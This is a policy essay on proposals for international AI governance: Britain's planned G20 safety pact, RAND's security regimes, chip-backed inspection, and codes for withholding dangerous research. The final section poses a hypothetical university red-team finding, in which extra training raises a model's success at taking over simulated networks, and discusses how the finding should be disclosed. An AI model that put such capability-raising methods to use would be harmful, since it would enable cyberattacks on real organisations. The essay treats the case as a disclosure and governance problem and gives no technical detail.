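Britain is due to take over the G20 presidency from the US at a summit in Miami in December 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group's leaders to agree an AI safety pact when they meet in Manchester in November 2027. Most of what is publicly known about the plan comes from a Politico analysis based largely on anonymous officials and industry figures. The Greek news site enikos.gr summarises that analysis.

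Burnham gave a parliamentary committee four principles for the pact: human control of AI, transparency about new discoveries in AI laboratories, independent checks on how developers manage risk, and making the most of the technology's benefits. He and his staff had worked on them over the previous weekend, when he also phoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A large cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions the week before had reportedly convinced him the matter was urgent.

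Few governments would object to the principles on human control and benefits. Trump and Xi have both endorsed some form of human control, and the principle on benefits requires nobody to give anything up. The other two principles are vaguer and would change what companies do. "Transparency" could mean telling the public about a discovery, telling one government, or telling all of the G20. If the discovery makes models much cheaper to train, telling all 21 members, including the European Union and the African Union, would greatly raise the chance of a leak. It would be safer for a company to give details only to its own government and for the other members to receive a general warning.

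Independent checks fit better with the findings of Bucknall and colleagues, who suggest that rivals could work together on audits whose results outsiders can verify, and on ways to confirm, without seeing a company's model weights, that it protects them. A G20 standard could specify what an auditor must examine and let each country appoint its own auditors.

British officials see two stages. The first is a set of technical standards, many already under discussion, that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. The second is a formal international agreement on regulation, which the US, China or both would probably resist.

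### The coalition of the willing, and those who may refuse

One senior figure familiar with the discussions said Britain needed something close to a "coalition of the willing", the name for the countries that have been planning Ukraine's security after the war. Another said success could be a victory for the middle powers. In such a coalition, governments that agree would go ahead without waiting for the rest, which avoids the problem Bostrom and colleagues describe, in which the most reluctant party decides for everyone. But Politico points out that the Ukraine coalition has spent almost two years on an arrangement that does not yet exist.

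The approach has a larger weakness when applied to AI, because most of the companies that can build a frontier model are American or Chinese. A coalition without either country would have few developers of its own to restrain. Its members could still require companies to meet the pact's standards before selling in their markets, as the EU does with its AI Act. That would give them some influence over a company that wants European or Japanese customers, but none over one that publishes its weights for free.

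Washington would probably object to international regulation in principle. The Trump administration has already accepted outside auditors in its own voluntary accord, so it might tolerate the first stage of the British plan if American companies chose the auditors. Beijing would presumably object that the UN, not a group of rich countries, should write rules for the world. Britain could offer to send the finished standards to the UN, but this would not address China's complaint about chip controls. A member of parliament from Burnham's own party said that neither government had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20, a problem British diplomats can fix themselves.

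Companies are divided. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration, so they could hardly oppose independent evaluation in principle. Transparency about discoveries would be more contentious, because companies such as Google already worry about exposing trade secrets. Self-supervision would make the first stage easier for companies to accept, but outsiders might be unable to tell whether companies were keeping their commitments, as with those made to the White House in 2023.

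According to Politico, Burnham hopes to follow the example of Gordon Brown, who used the British G20 presidency after the 2008 financial crisis to unite rich countries behind stronger financial regulation. Those governments had just seen banks fail and knew the damage that inaction had done. AI has caused alarming incidents in 2026, but nothing on that scale, so leaders have less reason to accept limits on their own companies.

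The timetable is slow, given that Burnham calls the danger urgent. Jonathan Black, who negotiated for earlier British prime ministers at the G20, expected only a general statement in Miami, with detailed talks to follow in 2027. The negotiators' meetings around the new year and in March usually settle what leaders will try to agree. Burnham told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. If a company restricts a model in December 2026 and open-weight developers stay four to seven months behind on cyber skills, as the British institute measured in July, they could match it between April and July 2027, months before the leaders meet in Manchester.

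## Proposals for a framework joining governments, companies and universities

Burnham's G20 pact has no text yet, but analysts outside government have proposed other arrangements in more detail. These proposals include an American office for pooling threat information, an international agency backed by control of chips, and an AI project run jointly by middle powers. They mostly join governments with companies and give universities only a small role. A separate proposal from Lancaster University gives researchers a procedure for deciding what to withhold.

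### Pooling threat information

When the US government and Anthropic clashed over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, they had no agreed set of facts. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went. She proposes that the United States create an AI threat fusion centre, where the government and the country's frontier developers would exchange information routinely instead of in a crisis.

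Companies and governments each have information the other needs. A company knows what its model can do and how customers have tried to misuse it. Intelligence agencies know more about who is seeking dangerous capabilities, but most of that knowledge is classified. If an agency learned that a foreign weapons programme lacked a particular skill and told a developer, the developer could check whether its next model supplied it.

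Hersman expects a later crisis to concern biology. She cites a 2025 study in which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that the test measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Companies and officials already have ways to warn each other about cyberattacks, because these are common, and the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws should give them another. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* treats the clearinghouse as part of an emerging national security framework. Hersman finds no established channel for warnings about biological misuse, which is rare.

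A warning from the centre might persuade a company to delay a model, but another body would need the power to order a delay. Companies outside the centre would miss its warnings, and allied governments and universities might too, unless someone inside passed them on. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses, because in June a report of one ended in a worldwide shutdown. They would probably share more if the centre's staff had no say in licences or penalties.

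### Security rules for developers

RAND researchers have designed more forceful arrangements. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts and studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They outlined four ways to make AI developers guard their systems.

| Model | Who takes part | Who checks | Strongest sanction |
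|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All developers of high-risk models | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Fines, or a halt to training or release |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to supply federal agencies | Accredited assessors and a federal office | Loss of permission to supply them |
| Industry certification | Developers that join a consortium | Independent auditors and a consortium committee | Loss of the certificate, with the reasons published |
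| Voluntary collaboration | Any developer that wishes to | No common body | None |

Under the government model, developers would report serious security incidents to the regulator within 72 hours and send it a risk report every quarter. Those that had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would face the strictest rules, including attempts by government hackers to break in. The regulator would publish common weaknesses without naming the companies that had them, but would name companies that broke the rules and failed to correct the violation.

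The industry consortium would bring together developers, security experts and non-voting government liaisons. A member would register its model, assess its own security and then submit to an outside audit. A committee would decide whether to certify the model, and a neutral panel would hear disputes. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. These rules would be much stricter than the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, under which sharing is optional.

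Developers might take rules they had helped to write more seriously, and their engineers would know which measures work. But a company could avoid the audit by not joining, damaging only its reputation. Mitch and colleagues therefore rate the likelihood of compliance as medium to low. They point out that even the industry-led regimes for electricity grids and payment cards depend on powers that governments have authorised. Large customers such as banks and hospitals could add some pressure to join by buying only from certified developers, since companies that stayed out would then lose sales.

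All four models deal mainly with theft, misuse and tampering. A company could presumably protect its weights well enough to pass an audit and then publish them, and these rules would hardly affect a university that trains no large models.

The government model also needs an act of Congress. On 1 October 2026 Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, warned against overregulating AI and urged closer work with industry (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*). The administration is more likely to accept certification, or conditions on its own purchases, than a new regulator with the power to stop a training run.

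### An agency backed by chips

A national regulator cannot make a foreign developer comply. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using chips to solve this problem. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the NPT is the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

The scheme starts with national rules. A developer would notify its government before a frontier training run, explain how it protects the model, and share its safety tests. Developers might later need regulators' approval before a training run and again before releasing the model. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. A government could also stop a company that refused oversight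 from accumulating enough chips for a frontier training run.

Belfield chose chips because so few companies make them. Many steps in their production involve only one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to chips picked at random in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. If a hidden run occupies a fraction f of the chips and the auditor challenges k of them, the chance of hitting at least one is

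1 − (1 − f)^k.

For a run that uses 5% of the chips, 60 challenges give about a 95% chance. The auditor would still have to rule out innocent reasons for a slow answer.

Belfield also proposes a partnership in which the US, its allies and companies would train frontier models together at heavily secured sites. Fewer organisations could then leak a model, but the most valuable weights would be in one project, with staff from several countries, that every hostile intelligence service would want to penetrate.

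The design assumes that the best models will continue to need enormous computing power. Belfield concedes that it would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites. Belfield also wants the threshold for oversight to rise over time, so that it covers only a few companies. If training came to need less computing power, models with dangerous abilities could fall below the threshold, as they could with the AI Diffusion rule's fixed one, and raising it would let this happen sooner.

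Chip controls also do little about weights that a developer has already published. China, the most important potential holdout, already faces American restrictions on advanced chips, so threatening to exclude it has much less effect. Offering to lift those restrictions would be a real inducement, but the US government was tightening them in November 2026. Belfield thought that building these institutions could take years or decades.

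### Joint development by middle powers

Governments that depend on American models might prefer to build their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published through an Oxford University institute, addresses what it calls bridge powers. These countries have skilled researchers, data and computing power, but not enough to sustain frontier development alone. The Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is one of the paper's 29 authors.

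Members would pool their resources at a few core sites and share the cost. The blueprint estimates that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the machines for it $20.6 billion, but warns that such figures are unreliable. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the US and China, but this includes Europeans and Canadians who now work for American companies and would have to be persuaded to leave.

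Founding members would have the fullest rights, and research partners could take part at a lower level. Members would regularly share research findings under an agreement protecting each participant's existing secrets and those they developed together. In return, members' companies would get cheap, guaranteed access to the models. Outsiders would face no penalty but would still depend on American or Chinese suppliers. Guaranteed access looks like a stronger inducement after the shutdown of June 2026 than it did when the blueprint appeared.

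The design is weak as a means of restraint. The founders would decide whether to license a model, host it centrally or publish its weights, and the blueprint provides no body to punish a member that leaks. Abecassis and colleagues list it as an advantage that members with different interests would find "blanket withholding harder to sustain". That would help spread the benefits of AI, but it is a drawback when the information is a dangerous method. The project would also add another holder of frontier weights.

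A group of middle powers building its own frontier model would still need chips, mostly from American companies, so the US government could slow it down. But with such a model, the group would have something to offer in negotiations over restraint, whereas most middle powers can currently only ask others to hold back.

### Deciding when a university may withhold research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of research practice that includes a procedure for academics who obtain a dangerous result, which none of the designs above provides. Researchers publish openly by default, but they can instead remove the dangerous details before publishing, share sensitive material only with vetted people, or announce that the work exists and release it later.

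A committee decides on each restriction. It includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who took no part in the study, and an outside expert. A company may use its own safety team instead of the outside expert when the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but it must still name an external reviewer for the more serious safety claims. Research used to justify deploying a model needs a standing body with recorded minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments.

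The committee must complete and sign a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how plausible and how serious the harm is;
- whether removing details or limiting access would reduce it;
- which level of disclosure the committee has chosen;
- the date or condition for looking at the decision again.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then records the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld (but not the material itself), the review date and the signatories' names. Anyone who thinks the restriction is too broad, or the committee is too close to the study, can demand a second review, in which at least half of the members must be new.

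Gregory Breit's 1940 committee worked in private, and authors had to trust it. The members of Navaie's committee would have to give their reasons on the form and put their names to the result, which should discourage a laboratory from calling a paper dangerous merely to hide its flaws. Navaie's procedure also judges individual results, whereas the Biosecurity Data Levels classify a whole type of data before anyone collects it.

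However, the log could help rivals find withheld information. Georgy Flerov had to infer from missing papers that American physicists were hiding something, but a rival could read it in the log. A spy who read that a named group had withheld prompts for cyberattacks would know whose computers to search. A committee could reduce this risk by describing the material in very general terms or delaying the entry, but outsiders would then find it harder to challenge the decision.

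Giving the lead researcher a seat on the committee is also questionable, because that person may want credit for publishing or may want to keep competitors away. The other members would have to outweigh either interest. Because the code covers research that claims to make AI safer, a team that found a cheaper way to train any model might not think to convene the committee, much as McMillan and Abelson did not think to withhold their uranium paper.

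Navaie expects journals, funders and laboratories to adopt the code, and they would have to enforce it, so a researcher who needed none of them could still post a paper online. Navaie tested the scoring system on eight published papers. The results suggest that raters can apply it fairly consistently, but they don't show that committees would make good decisions about what to withhold.

### What inspection achieved in earlier agreements

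*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements for other dangerous technologies and concludes that verification is essential. The contrast between the chemical and biological weapons treaties supports this conclusion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can request an inspection of another with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union belonged to it but still ran a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people, which came to light only when scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

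International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors missed Iran's secret nuclear work until an Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002. The inspectors then confirmed the violation. This makes protecting whistleblowers, which Mitch and colleagues include in their government model, seem as important as inspections. Inspectors were also useful after the US withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, because their reports showed that Iran at first kept to the deal's limits.

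Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, 16 years after the convention took effect, and went on using chemical weapons. The members suspended its rights in 2021, but Russia protected it with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. Syria joined in the middle of a civil war, and one case cannot show how late joiners usually behave. Still, the case suggests that members of an AI agreement should inspect a newcomer before giving it sensitive information, rather than rely on its signature.

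Members also need a way to expel one another. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates states' export controls on weapons and related technology, decides everything by consensus and has no procedure for expulsion. Russia used its membership to block updates to the control lists, so other countries had to impose new controls outside the arrangement. An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have a similar weakness if it referred violations to the UN Security Council, since the US and China could veto action against themselves.

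### Inducing, excluding or punishing holdouts

Whether a company or state joins depends partly on what it gains by staying out. Suppose A is the value of the access that members receive, P is the penalty for an outsider that releases restricted information, q is the chance of having to pay it, and G is the gain from releasing it. A party that weighs only these things will join if

A + qP > G.

If a developer expects to earn $200 million by publishing a model, values access at $50 million and faces a 20% chance of a $500 million penalty, joining is worth $150 million and it will stay out. Doubling the chance of punishment to 40% raises the value of joining to $250 million, enough for it to join. But if no court can fine the developer, the chance of punishment is zero and the size of the fine makes no difference.

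Access is then the only inducement left. Governments have used it before: the nuclear and chemical agencies help their members with the peaceful uses of those technologies, and the G7's "trusted partners" scheme would have offered access to American models. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it from a member that cheats. This makes the model a convenient reward but a less attractive one, as allied users discovered in June. Chips are a more durable reward because the supplier has little control over them once they arrive, but they also help the recipient build a dangerous model of its own.

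Exclusion works best against a party that has no other supplier. It pushes other parties to build their own chips and models, and it can hurt members if they stop exchanging warnings with those they exclude. The compromise that would suit the Frontier Model Forum would also work here. Members would share urgent warnings with everyone but keep models, chips and detailed research to themselves.

Liability can apply to companies that never agreed to a restraint, just as the EU's AI Act can apply to developers that rejected its Code of Practice. Its strength depends on the details, as the fines in RAND's government model show. For the most serious failures, fines start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1 billion. One with $1 billion in revenue would reach its limit of $20 million after two days,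 and a start-up with no sales would owe almost nothing. Yet a start-up can publish dangerous weights as easily as a large company can, so for small developers a power to suspend the release would matter much more than a fine.

A court could instead make a publisher compensate the victims of attacks that used its model. The victims would have to prove that the attacker used that model and could not have carried out the attack with another, which would be difficult when several similar models are available. The American executive order of June 2026 directs prosecutors towards people who use AI to attack computers in the US. This may deter some attackers, but it does not target the model's publisher.

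Countries can strengthen their defences without the consent of holdouts. When the Five Eyes agencies called for faster patching in June, they expected models capable of serious attacks to be widely available within months. The Cipher Brief notes that the remedies were familiar and that outside experts did not consider the threat wholly new. Countries should strengthen their defences whatever else they agree, because doing so protects them against criminals and thieves as well as companies that publish high-risk information. Defences are a poorer substitute for restraint in biology than in cybersecurity.

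### A dangerous method found at a university

Suppose a university team in Canada is studying how well an American company's model resists misuse. The team finds a short course of extra training that raises the model's success at taking over a simulated company network from 5% of attempts to 60%. The company hosts the model and sells this kind of extra training as a service. A sensible order for telling people would be:

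| Order | Who | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The head of the laboratory | The result, with an instruction to make no further copies |
| 2 | The American company | The full method, over a secure channel |
| 3 | Canada's AI safety institute | The result, and the method if it can test it securely |
| 4 | The US testing centre | The same, from the company or the Canadian institute |
| 5 | Other developers | Enough detail to test and protect their own models |
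| 6 | Allied cyber agencies | A warning that omits the method |
| 7 | The public | An entry in the log, once the company has blocked the method |

The team should tell the company on the first day, because only the company can block the method on its own servers. This needn't wait for the university's committee to finish its form, since a private warning is not publication. Once the company has been warned, the committee can take longer to decide what to publish. If the method also works on open-weight models, nobody can block it on every copy, so the committee would have reason to withhold it for longer, and the cyber agencies should get their warning sooner.

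Suppose RAND's industry consortium existed and the company belonged to it. The company would have to report security incidents and significant changes to its model. A weakness discovered by an outside laboratory might count as neither, so the company could fix its own service without telling anyone. If it did report the method, the report would go to the consortium, whose government liaisons would presumably be American. The Canadian government would find out only if the university told it. Developers outside the consortium might not be told, although the method could work on their models too.

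The consortium would have no power over the university, which has no certificate to lose. Navaie's procedure would fill part of this gap by giving the team a proper way to withhold the paper, but it doesn't require the committee to warn the company or a government. A journal or funder could add that requirement in one sentence. The consortium could accept reports from outsiders and require members to pass on confirmed dangers within 72 hours, the limit RAND's government model sets for security incidents.

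Under Belfield's agency, both countries would have regulators, and the agency would connect them. A warning could travel from Ottawa to Washington through people who already knew each other. But nothing would activate this system, because developers' duties begin with a large training run and the Canadian team altered a finished model. If the original training took 10^26 operations and the extra training took 10^21, the team used a hundred-thousandth as much computing power. The chip auditors would see nothing unusual, and the company would have passed its tests before anyone knew of the method. Regulators would need the power to reopen an approval when new evidence appeared, and universities would need a duty to supply that evidence.

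The agency's main penalty, cutting off access to advanced chips, would not fit the case either, because a university has few to lose. If the team posted its method online, the agency could threaten to withdraw Canada's certification, but cutting off a whole country's chips over one paper would be disproportionate and would not undo the publication.

Both designs also leave open who decides when the two countries disagree. The US could bar foreign nationals from the model, as it did in June, which would prevent the Canadian team from checking whether the company's repair worked. The university's committee might conclude that the repair had removed the danger and approve publication while American officials still wanted the method kept secret. An American order could bind the company, but it could not stop a Canadian journal from printing the paper.
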